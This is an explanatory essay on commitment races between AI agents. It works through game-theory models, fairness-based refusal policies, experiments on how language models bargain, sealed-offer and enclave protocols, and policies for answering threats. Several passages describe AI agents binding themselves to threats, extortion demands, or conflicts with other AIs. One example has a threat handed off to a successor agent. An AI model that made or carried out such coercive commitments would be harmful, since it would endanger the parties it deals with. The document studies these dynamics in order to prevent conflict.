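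In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) build on Crawford's work with a simpler model. Each bargainer can try to bind itself to a demand at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Ellingsen and Miettinen solve the model by repeatedly discarding any strategy that does worse than another against everything the opponent might still do.

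A bargainer has no reason to pay to bind itself to a low demand, because it could get at least as much by waiting. Once both have discarded low demands, any two commitments clash, so the size of a demand matters only when the other side isn't bound, and then the best demand is the whole 100. Both would be better off if they made moderate demands, but neither can encourage the other to wait by lowering its demand, because the other won't see the change in time.

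Suppose each attempt to commit to claiming all 100 units succeeds nine times in ten, and the bargainers split the units evenly if neither is committed. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whatever it does. If B's attempt fails, A gets 50 units by not trying and an average of 95 by trying. A should therefore try, as long as trying uses few resources, and so should B. Both attempts then succeed 81% of the time, leaving both bargainers with nothing.

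If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, conflict occurs with probability *q*², so a more reliable device leaves both sides worse off. When attempts succeed 50% of the time, the bargainers clash in 25% of cases and get 37.5 each on average, before subtracting the cost of the attempt. When attempts succeed 90% of the time, they average 9.5 each.

If attempts never fail, three outcomes are possible. In two of them, one bargainer commits and takes everything, while the other waits because an attempt would only waste the fee. In the third, both randomise and conflict is very likely. With a fee of 1 unit, each would attempt to commit 98% of the time, and they would clash 96% of the time. A smart contract brings *q* close to 1. This reliability is useful for keeping promises, but when two agents make demands at the same time, it removes the failed attempts that could have prevented a conflict.

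A group of three or more agents can protect itself against incompatible demands by not giving every member a veto, an option that two agents bargaining alone don't have. In Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), players can declare before each vote that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a proposal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule, presumably because the others can leave out a player who asks for too much.

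### Slow and fast verification

An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example of such a clash. Two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

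Suppose A and B each become ready to commit at a random moment within the same hour, and each then binds itself to a demand of 60 unless it has already verified a demand from the other. They collide 75% of the time if verification takes 30 minutes, 19% of the time if it takes 6 minutes, and about 0.3% of the time if it takes 6 seconds.

Faster verification avoids collisions, but it also makes being first more valuable. If verification is nearly instant, the faster agent gets 60 and the slower one gets 40, so being first is worth 20 units. If the demand is 90 instead, being first is worth 80. Each agent then has a reason to get ready sooner, for example by spending less time considering whether its demand is sensible.

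The race can also bring the collisions back, because it shortens the gap between the two commitments, and verification has to be fast compared with that gap. If both agents cut their preparation so much that they commit at random moments within the same minute, a 6-second delay again makes them collide 19% of the time.

A blockchain could prevent collisions because it puts all transactions in a single order. An agent's contract could bind it only if no incompatible demand appears earlier on the ledger. The agent would lose little by including this condition, because its own commitment couldn't change an earlier irrevocable demand. One demand would still have to come first, though, and a block producer could sell that place to the higher bidder. The other agent would still be left with 40 or 10.

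### Withdrawing after a clash

Agents could also try to avoid a clash by each promising to withdraw its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent may prefer an unconditional commitment, because if the other side saw that the agent would withdraw, it could exploit this by making a high demand.

In the example with a demand of 60, the withdrawal clause leaves the agents with the same problem. If both include the clause, both withdraw and they split the units evenly. If only one does, it withdraws and gets 40, while the other gets 60. If neither does, both get nothing. These are the payoffs from the original table, with "withdraws after a clash" in place of "waits". Each agent therefore still makes a firm demand one time in five, and both get nothing 4% of the time. If agents can choose their own demands, the clause is riskier, because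 a firm opponent could demand 99.

Agents do better with a stricter clause that withdraws their demand only if the other's demand contains the same clause. Two agents with this clause split the units evenly, and neither can gain by removing it, since a firm demand would then leave both with nothing. The clause applies CliqueBot's approach to bargaining and has the same weakness, because both agents must have chosen matching clauses before they knew each other's plans. An agent with the clause also gets nothing against a firm demand, when it could have had 40 by waiting. The Center's own research concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

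### DiGiovanni's bargaining model

In these examples, an agent either commits fully or not at all, and it knows how likely its opponent is to commit. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, two agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource, which could be computing power, a legal settlement or the rules of behaviour for a successor AI that they train together.

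The model has two phases, separated by a time *T*, the first moment at which each agent knows which program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs bargain. They tell each other their demands and what they will do if there is no deal, then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. Before *T*, each agent can bind itself in some way, open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking or by developing better commitment devices.

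A program can adapt its demand to the other program instead of holding to a fixed demand or giving in. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program for Alice that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Alice's program gets the whole resource if Bob's takes whatever is left, splits it evenly if Bob's insists on half, and fights if Bob's insists on 70%.

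An agent can also commit to part of a policy early and leave the rest for later. It could rule out accepting less than half, or leave its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. This should reduce the pressure to decide everything at once, because the agent can protect its position while it works out the details. But partial commitments can also clash. In Kokotajlo's example, the AI systems committed only to a definition of bullying, and this still led to a war.

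DiGiovanni considers it especially important not to assume that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium. In the example with a demand of 60, a small error in the agents' beliefs can determine whether they reach a fair deal or none. The 4% collision rate depends on each agent knowing that the other commits 20% of the time. If each instead believes that the other commits only 10% of the time, committing seems worth 54 and waiting 49, so both commit and collide. If each believes the figure is 30%, committing seems worth 42 and waiting 47, so both wait and split the units evenly.

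Agents that bargained with each other repeatedly could correct such errors. But two powerful AI systems may have only one chance to bargain over something important, and the race discourages them from learning more about each other before committing.

For simplicity, the model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two of them interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. It also ignores the choices of the people who build the agents. For now, it describes the decisions agents face in a race but doesn't predict how the race will end.

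### Would a sensible agent give in?

Commitment races depend on agents giving in to demands because the other agent committed first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that a sensible agent wouldn't do this. If he considered 50 units fair and another agent demanded 60, he would agree with probability slightly less than five sixths. The other agent would then get slightly less than 50 on average, so it would gain nothing by demanding 60, however early it committed.

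This policy would also make disputes about fairness less destructive. If B considers 50 fair and A demands 67, B would agree about three times in four, so they would lose about a quarter of their deals but wouldn't go to war.

Kokotajlo agrees that an agent worth calling rational would probably handle such demands well. It would not be a consequentialist in his narrow sense, because its answer would depend on more than the consequences of accepting or refusing this particular offer. He worries that the AI systems people build may not be like this. Standard game theory recommends the best response to whatever the opponent has done, and an AI could learn to do this early in its development. It might already be in a commitment race by the time it could adopt a better policy.

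Timing also matters for an agent that refuses unfair demands. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that a potential victim can protect itself by committing not to give in, but only if it does so before the threatener commits. If the other agent has already committed to demanding 60, a victim that refuses one time in six loses nearly 7 units on average. Refusing may still be worthwhile if it deters others, but an agent that expects to meet many firm demands may decide that the losses are too large.

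Martín Soto makes a more general argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best under its initial beliefs, even after it learns more. Soto argues that advanced AI systems that reason this way could still end up in conflict if their initial beliefs led them to commit to aggressive policies, although some people expect such reasoning to keep them out of races. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, but later wrote that he was glad he couldn't commit to it.

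Yudkowsky replied to Soto that learning more can't harm an updateless agent unless someone deliberately punishes it for knowing, because the agent responds to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted.

Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely, but answered that the difficult decision is whether to let its actions depend on what it learns. Adapting to an opponent's commitments can avoid collisions, but the opponent may exploit an agent that does this. Refusing to adapt makes the agent harder to exploit but collisions more likely. The better choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs about its opponents, and no rule gives the right answer for all initial beliefs. Two agents with different initial beliefs may therefore choose incompatible policies, even if both reason correctly from those beliefs.

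Greater intelligence might not solve this problem. Soto compares beating a human at Go, which gets easier as an AI improves, with beating a copy of itself, which doesn't. More intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share. Soto shows only that we shouldn't take the first effect for granted, not that the second is stronger.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) accepts that two sides could lock themselves into threats and then have to carry them out, but disputes that time pressure would force them to commit so quickly. This pressure depends partly on whether each agent can see the other's demand before making its own. In one version of Poulsen and Roos's game it can't, so committing early gains nothing, although the demands may still clash.

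### How language models play these games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports how 25 language models played 38 games, including Nash's demand game and Chicken. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see the full history of play.

The models played cautiously. In the demand game, demands by Anthropic's models ranged from 32% to 41% of the total. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, but when different models played each other, average demands ranged only from 32% to 51%. Two demands of 41% are compatible but leave 18% of the total unclaimed. In Chicken, 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking score below 0.09, meaning they took the risky option in fewer than one round in ten.

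Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models' demands when bargaining fell in the same range regardless of how often they cooperated. A developer therefore can't infer how hard an agent will bargain from how often it cooperates.

These results don't show whether the models would race to commit. The models chose at the same time in every round and had no way to bind themselves, so none could gain by acting early. They could also punish an aggressive opponent in later rounds, which may have encouraged moderation. The nine frontier models played each game only once against each of several scripted strategies, and the matches between different models mostly involved cheaper models.

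Caution could even make a race more likely, because an agent gains more by committing when its opponent rarely commits. Suppose an agent in the 100-unit game expects its opponent to commit 9% of the time. On average, it would get about 55 units by committing to demand 60, or about 82 by committing to demand 90, but less than 50 by waiting.

There is also some evidence that newer models give in easily. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sold their equipment for nothing or almost nothing when the buyer had the final say on price. They behaved much more like Kokotajlo's cowards than like Yudkowsky's sensible agent. But neither side could choose to commit. To find out whether such agents would race to commit, researchers would have to let them decide when to bind themselves, vary how long verification takes, and record how much the agents learn about each other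 before committing.

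## Sealed binding offers between AI agents

In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, B could remove A's first-mover advantage by choosing not to look at A's demand, because a demand B hasn't seen can't change what B asks for. Sealed offers protect both sides in this way, because each side commits to an offer that stays hidden until the other has committed too.

Sealed binding offers put the agents in Nash's demand game. An agent gains nothing by sealing its demand an hour early, so it can use that hour to think or learn about the other side. But if both agents demand 60 out of 100, both still get nothing. A seal also doesn't hide an offer from someone who can predict it by running a copy of the agent.

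A hash stops an agent from changing its sealed offer, but a binding protocol must also stop the agent from refusing to open it. Suppose a seller has sealed an ask of 40, a buyer has sealed an offer of 60, and the rules set the price at the midpoint, 50. If the seller opens first, the buyer can keep its offer closed and propose 40 instead. A deposit of more than 10, which the buyer loses unless it opens its offer, would prevent this. But the agents must set the deposit before they know each other's offers, so it has to cover the largest gain either could make by backing out. A trusted program that opens both offers together avoids this problem.

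### How much trade each rule allows

If agents don't know each other's limits, the rules also affect how many deals go through. Suppose a buyer's value *v* and a seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own number. A trade creates a gain of *v* − *c*. If every trade with a positive gain went through, the average gain across all pairs, including those that don't trade, would be 1/6.

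Under the first rule, the seller names a price *p* that the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller maximises (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*) by choosing *p* = (1 + *c*)/2. For a given cost, the possible gains are (1 − *c*)²/2. Buyers whose value lies between *c* and *p* refuse, which loses gains of (1 − *c*)²/8. This loss is a quarter of the possible gains whatever the cost, so the rule realises 75% of them.

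Now let both agents submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer *b* is at least as high as the seller's ask *s*. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this rule in 1983 and found an equilibrium in which both offers are linear in the agents' private numbers. To derive it, suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask *L*. If the buyer raises its offer slightly, it wins some extra trades, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to *b* − *L*. At the best offer, the two effects balance:

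*v* − *b* = (*b* − *L*)/2, so *b* = (2*v* + *L*)/3.

By the same reasoning, the seller asks *s* = (2*c* + *H*)/3, where *H* is the buyer's highest offer. Setting *c* = 0 gives *L* = *H*/3, and setting *v* = 1 gives *H* = (2 + *L*)/3. The solution is *L* = 1/4 and *H* = 3/4, and therefore

*b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and *s* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The agents trade only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. A positive difference *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6.

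| Rule | Share of possible gains | Share of worthwhile deals completed | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller names the price | 75% | 50% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Buyer names the price | 75% | 50% | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Price fixed at 0.5, either may refuse | 75% | 50% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Sealed offers, trade at the midpoint | 84% | 56% | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Even with sealed offers, agents miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the least to gain. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they don't trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule does better in this example if both agents take part voluntarily and nobody else puts in money.

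The 84% figure also assumes that the agents settle on the linear equilibrium. In another equilibrium of the same rule, every seller with a cost below 0.5 asks 0.5 and every buyer with a value above 0.5 offers 0.5, which gives the same result as a fixed price. If sellers always ask 1 and buyers always offer 0, nobody trades, and neither side can gain by changing its own offer. The advantage of sealed offers over an ultimatum here is modest and depends on both agents expecting the same style of bargaining.

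### Protocols that hide part of the negotiation

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) as a standard for messages between agents, and more than 150 organisations have adopted it. It specifies how messages travel but not what makes a negotiation fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a sealed-bid format for A2A. Each bidder sends the auctioneer its bid and a hash of the bid, and the auctioneer may not forward either to the other bidders before the auction closes. The bidders then reveal their bids, which others can check against the hashes. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A program between the agents returns any message that breaks the rules, such as a bid revealed too early.

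Rival bidders cannot see the bids, but the auctioneer sees them and could leak them to a rival. The hash commits a bidder to its bid, but the format includes no deposit to make the winner pay.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two small Llama models, in which three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every time. With one model, that bidder bid exactly 90 in every auction, while with the other it bid between 75 and 100 and bid 90 only once. The tests measured who won and whether the winner bid its true value, but not whether the sealing worked.

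In this kind of auction, a bidder can do no better than bid its true value. Two agents trading with each other can't use the same rule without a subsidy. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.2, the buyer would pay 0.2 and the seller would receive 0.8, so someone else would have to supply the other 0.6. The midpoint rule needs no subsidy, but under it a model that always bids its true value would earn less than it could by bidding strategically.

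*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend their owners' money. The agents encrypt their offers against outsiders, but the counterparty reads each offer as it arrives, so making the first firm offer still gives an agent the usual advantage. By default, talks can last up to ten rounds and 24 hours. If the agents agree, the protocol computes a hash of the last offer, which they can include in a payment commitment that states the item, price, currency, delivery deadline and arbitrator. Both agents sign the commitment, so neither can later claim that they agreed on different terms.

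A rejected offer ends the talks and binds nobody. Either side can also cancel a signed commitment before the buyer puts money in escrow. An outside contract handles the escrow. Wang has released the software with 208 tests of its components, but has not yet published the planned measurements of its security and speed. In *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025), an agent likewise signs a binding commitment only after the two sides agree on terms.

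In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) hide the agents' price limits instead of their offers. Before bargaining, the agents encrypt the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would accept. They then run a joint computation that reveals only whether a deal is possible. If it isn't, the talks end. Otherwise, they exchange open offers, each with a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies within the sender's hidden limits. Once the two offers are close enough, the agents trade at the midpoint. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, they stop without a deal.

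Roy and Singh tested the system in controlled scenarios based on insurance and procurement data. On average, 87% of negotiations succeeded. Without the check for overlap, the success rate fell by 8 percentage points, although some of this difference may come from counting negotiations where no deal was possible as failures. Roy and Singh acknowledge that agents can still reveal their limits through how they bargain, for example by replying quickly to a price they would accept.

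An agent can also use the check to probe the other side's limit, since nothing forces it to enter its own true limit. If a seller enters 60 and the answer is yes, it learns that the buyer can pay at least 60. If the seller could repeat the check with new numbers, it would need at most seven attempts to find the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 to 100. Each agent should therefore be able to enter only one number per deal.

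### Negotiating inside attested hardware

Sometimes an agent has to reveal more than a price. An inventor may have to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it, but an investor who has heard the idea can use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
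2. The seller's agent reveals the invention to the buyer's agent inside the enclave, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either agent leaves, or a time limit that both sides agreed on runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

If a negotiation fails, the owners learn only that it failed. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 without it. Without protection, the seller keeps the invention to itself and gets 40, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the enclave, the two split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30.

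This works only if breaking into the enclave costs more than the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that several providers would have to collude to read it. Suppose each provider involved in a breach has a 50% chance of giving it away, and each would lose $10 million if that happened. Under their formula, a secret worth up to $10 million is safe if one provider can read it alone, and a secret worth up to $210 million is safe if three must collude.

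*NDAI Agreements* presents a theoretical model. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how language models would behave in such a negotiation. They asked ten models to play the seller's agent for ten inventions and varied the information the models had about their surroundings. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

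| Evidence in the prompt | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Statement that there is no enclave | 0.30 |
| Statement that there is an enclave | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a hardware check that passes | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a hardware check that fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had on an unsupported claim of safety, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, proof of safety added almost nothing to the unsupported claim. This is bad for sealed negotiation because a partner can gain a lot by claiming that the enclave is real, even dishonestly, and little more by proving it. However, the models weren't inside an enclave, and a low score could reflect a bargaining tactic as well as distrust.

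An agent can also commit by deleting information. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug and believes the seller would accept $2,000. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each waits for the other to give in, not knowing whether the other is too stubborn to do so. Suppose the buyer can make itself forget how long it has been waiting, and the seller can see this. Every moment then looks the same to the buyer, so it never reaches the point of giving up, and the seller accepts $4,000. The buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain because only the buyer can forget. If both could, they might well deadlock again.

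The same ability can protect the targets of threats. In another example, a gang kills business owners who offer too little money, so that later owners will pay more. If all the owners forget the past killings, and the gang sees that they have, its reputation is worthless and it does better to accept small payments. An owner who forgets alone is no safer, because the gang still wants to intimidate the others.

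### Opening a seal early

An agent can reveal its sealed offer early, using the same proof it would give later. Suppose A has sealed a demand of 90 and B hasn't sealed anything yet. A can send B the number and the random value used in the hash. B can then check that A is bound to 90, and its best reply is to ask for 10, which puts them back in the ultimatum game.

In the trading example, a buyer that sees the seller's ask will offer exactly that amount or nothing, so the ask becomes a take-it-or-leave-it price. If sellers always opened their sealed offers to buyers and set their asks accordingly, their average gain would rise by about 19%, from 0.070 to 0.083, while the buyers' would fall by 41%. Buyers could do the same to sellers, so agents might race to open their offers instead of racing to commit.

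In the linear equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* expects to gain (3/4 − *c*)²/2 if its offer stays sealed, as long as *c* is below 3/4, and (1 − *c*)²/4 if it opens the offer, so sellers with costs below about 0.15 do better with a sealed offer. But if only these sellers keep their offers sealed, buyers can infer that a sealed offer comes from a low-cost seller and may offer less. This gives these low-cost sellers a reason to open their offers too.

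An agent can prove a limit on its offer without revealing the offer itself. If a seller proves that its ask is at least 0.6, the buyer knows that any offer below 0.6 will fail. Roy and Singh's agents already prove that a price lies within a hidden range, and the same technique could work here. In Wang's protocol, an owner signs a certificate that states the most its agent can spend without approval. An agent that shows a seller a limit of 40 is in much the same position as Schelling's house buyer. The limit is less firm than the house buyer's bet, though, because the owner can raise it with a fingerprint or face scan.

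B can defend itself by sealing its own offer before it reads anything from A. A public timestamp then proves that A's message could not have influenced B's offer, so B doesn't have to prove that it never read the message. The danger is therefore limited to the time between the first sealed offer and the second. Albayaydh and Zhao's checking program would block an early reveal within the protocol, but it can't stop agents from communicating outside it.

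A stronger solution would prevent an agent from proving what its sealed offer says before the offers are opened, even if it wants to, just as a secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted. Cryptographers call electronic voting systems with this property receipt-free. None of the protocols above has it, and applying the idea to bargaining is an inference from voting.

One way would be for an enclave to choose the random value and keep it secret, so that the sender cannot prove what it offered. Another would be to let agents secretly replace their sealed offers until the deadline. Estonia's online elections similarly let people vote again and count only the last vote, so a voter cannot easily prove which vote will count. If A showed B a sealed demand of 90, B would know that A could still replace it, so A could not prove its final demand.

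Neither method prevents A from binding itself somewhere else. A could put 50 units into a separate smart contract that destroys them if A settles for less than 90. If the final price appears on a public ledger, the contract can enforce this penalty without access to the sealed offers. Keeping the price off the ledger would help, but B still couldn't be sure that A had made no other arrangement.

The enclave's signed statement could also serve as a receipt. If it covers A's instructions as well as the negotiation program, A can publish the instructions and let B confirm that they include "never accept less than 90". A designer who wants to prevent this should have the enclave certify the shared program but not each agent's private instructions.

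### Clashes and second rounds

Even when sealing works, the agents can end up with incompatible instructions. In the invention example, the buyer might secretly cap its agent's budget at 45, hoping the seller will take anything over 40. Stephenson and colleagues have the seller's agent leave if the payment is less than the agreed bargaining method would give, which is 70 here. A buyer that knows this has no reason to set a low cap. If the buyer doesn't know and sets the cap at 45, the talks fail, the enclave deletes the invention, and both sides are worse off than if they had divided the gains equally.

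A second round could let the agents reach a deal after a clash, but it also encourages them to ask for more in the first. Suppose A expects B to demand either 40 or 50 of 100 units. A can safely demand 50, or it can demand 60 and risk a clash. If a clash leaves both with nothing, demanding 60 is better only if A thinks there is more than an 83% chance that B will demand 40. That threshold falls to 33% if a second round gives each agent 45 after a clash, and to 71% if it gives each agent 25. A second round that gives the agents less therefore discourages high demands more, but it also wastes more when a clash happens.

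If the protocol reveals both offers after a failed round, each agent can use the other's offer against it in the next round. Agents that expect this will make offers that disclose less from the start.

*Conditional Recall* gives a related example in which a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't change. If the seller remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 at first and doubles the price after a sale. Customers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse to buy on the first day to avoid the higher price, and the seller earns 0.45 on average. If the seller can prove that it will forget, it charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.50. A sealed protocol may likewise need to delete failed offers before it allows a second round, although the agents would then have less information for avoiding another clash.

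### Who sets the deadline

Someone also has to decide when bargaining ends. If a seller makes an offer that expires in one minute and binds itself never to make another, the offer becomes an ultimatum, and the buyer may not have time to look for another seller.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's format for ordinary two-party bargaining, a technical setting can have this effect. The agents take turns making open offers, and the last turn is fixed when the negotiation is set up. Suppose A makes offers on odd turns and B on even turns. If turn 7 is the last turn for offers, B must accept A's final offer or get nothing. If turn 8 is the last, B has the advantage instead. Between purely self-interested agents that lose nothing by waiting, this could decide who gets 99 units and who gets 1, so neither agent should be able to choose the last turn alone. The protocol could pick who makes the last offer at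 random, but the split would still be lopsided. If both agents instead submitted sealed offers in the last round, neither could make an ultimatum, although their offers might be incompatible.

Sealed offers also need a fair deadline. An agent that sets the closing time can prepare its own offer in advance and leave the other agent only a second to respond, forcing it to guess or miss the deal. Both sides should agree on the time limit before either submits an offer, as in Stephenson and colleagues' proposal.

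A short deadline can also hurt the agent that sets it. In Wang's protocol, an agent that wants to exceed its spending limit asks its owner for approval, and the owner has 30 minutes by default to answer. Suppose a buyer's agent can spend only 40 without approval, and the seller gives it one minute to accept a price of 60. If the owner would have agreed but doesn't answer within that minute, the seller loses the sale.

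## Policies for answering threats without rewarding them

Agents race to commit because they expect others to give way. A target can remove this incentive by adopting a policy that keeps threateners from gaining anything. It can refuse every threat, stop listening, or refuse just often enough to cancel the threatener's gain. The two sides can also arrange for failed negotiations to do less damage, which limits the harm threats cause but may leave them as rewarding as before.

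### Never giving in

In the server outage example, A can cause an outage that costs B 10 and A itself 1, and it demands 9 to refrain. B is safe if it commits to never paying and A learns of this before committing to the threat. But if A has already deployed a program that will cause the outage unless B pays, B loses 10 by refusing and only 9 by paying.

Suppose every attacker would threaten a target that always pays, and a share *s* of them would also threaten a target that never pays, because they commit without checking the target's policy. For each attacker, B loses 9 if it always pays and 10*s* on average if it never pays, so refusing is better if *s* is below 90%. If attackers demanded only 2, refusing would be better only if *s* were below 20%. Never paying is hardest to justify when demands are small, although a target known to pay 2 can expect the next attacker to demand more.

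Some threateners carry out a threat after the target refuses so that people will believe their next one. According to the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, such a show of ruthlessness probably hurts the threatener more than it helps in most cases, but it can earn respect in the mafia or among schoolchildren.

An agent that commits to never giving in to threats also has to define what counts as a threat. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant for not paying rent is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, because he would rather let the flat to someone who pays. A tenant who refused to give in to anything resembling a threat would lose their home. But if the rule makes an exception for warnings, threateners will try to disguise their threats as warnings. A company can do something similar by sending unhappy customers to staff who have no power to grant refunds, so that its refusal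 looks unavoidable. An AI agent could hand its threat to a successor that wants to carry it out. To catch this, the target's rule would have to consider why the successor wants to do so.

The threatener can also commit itself, as the target does, to making its threat regardless of what the target has committed to. This benefits the threatener if targets usually give in to threateners that have made this commitment, just as refusing benefits the target if threateners usually give up on targets that have committed to refuse.

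### Closing the information channel

Sometimes an agent knows how it wants to bargain but can't yet prove that it will bargain that way. In an example from DiGiovanni, Alice is in this position, and Bob could use the delay to commit to a high demand. He would want to do so only if he expected his commitment to influence her. Alice can therefore close the channel through which she would learn of it, such as a server they both trust, until she has made her own commitment.

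This defence, like choosing not to look at the other player's demand, works only if Bob knows about it. If he has closed his channel too, he may not find out, and both players may then commit to high demands, each believing the other is still listening. DiGiovanni calls the move risky for this reason.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and Alice will demand 50 if she closes the channel that lets her see Bob's demand. If Bob knows she has closed it, he demands 50 too. If he doesn't know, he binds himself to a demand of 60 and both get nothing. Had Alice kept the channel open, she would have taken the remaining 40. If *m* is the chance that Bob doesn't know, closing the channel gives Alice 50(1 − *m*) on average, which is more than 40 only if *m* is below 20%. If Bob would demand 90 instead of 60, the limit rises to 80%, because Alice would get only 10 by keeping the channel open.

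An agent that closes a channel to block threats also blocks promises and anything else that would help the two sides avoid a clash. DiGiovanni's model does not specify whether one agent can force another to verify its commitments. If it can, the target cannot block threats by closing the channel.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair demands with a calculated probability is a compromise between always refusing and always giving in. If the proposer's fair share is *F* and it demands a larger share *k*, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below *F*/*k*. For a fair share of 50 and a demand of 70, *F*/*k* is about 71.4%. If the responder accepts 71% of the time, the proposer gets an average of 49.7, slightly less than its fair share.

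The table shows what happens at the limit, where the proposer averages exactly 50:

| Proposer demands | Limit on acceptance | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 44.4 |

This policy gives these proposers no reason to be greedy, and it loses the responder less than always refusing, which would get it nothing from any of them. But the responder needs a way to bind itself to the random choice, because when the draw requires it to refuse a demand of 70, it would rather take the remaining 30 than get nothing.

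The same reasoning applies to threats. If a threatener gains *g* when the target complies and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the threatener loses on average when the target complies with a probability below *c*/(*g* + *c*). In the outage example, *g* is 9 and *c* is 1, so B must comply less than 10% of the time to make the threat unprofitable, which is nearly the same as never giving in. If A instead lost 91 by carrying out the threat, B could comply up to 91% of the time without making the threat profitable.

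In the coin game, where the threat is mutual annihilation, any chance of refusal deters agent 1. But if agent 1 has armed its program anyway, even a small chance of refusal is also a chance that both agents are destroyed.

### Different ideas of fairness

The idea goes back to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which describes two agents that play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. The second agent would do better by accepting than under mutual defection, but an agent known to accept such offers would never get a better one.

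Yudkowsky would refuse that offer, but he would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other agent 11. Both would get less than the 12 he considers fair, so the other agent would gain nothing by insisting on its own terms. If the other agent sincerely believes that a fair deal gives Yudkowsky 11 and itself 13, it can also accept the 10–11 deal, because Yudkowsky gets less than it thinks he deserves.

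In this version, each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair and prepares a list of concessions, each leaving both agents with less than the one before. An agent that thinks 100 each is fair might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very different. Random refusal similarly lowers both agents' expected payoffs, but doesn't require them to find deals that are worse for both.

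Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler proposal, under which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. Suppose A and B each believe they deserve 60 of 100 units. Under Armstrong's proposal, each gets 40 and they waste 20. With random refusal, A asks for 60. B thinks A deserves 40, so it accepts about two times in three. A then averages 40 and B about 27, so they waste about 33.

The weakness of Armstrong's proposal is that an agent's idea of fairness affects only the other agent's share. An agent loses nothing by deciding that the other deserves less, so it could do this out of spite or threaten to do it. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent that decides the other deserves less also reduces its own payoff.

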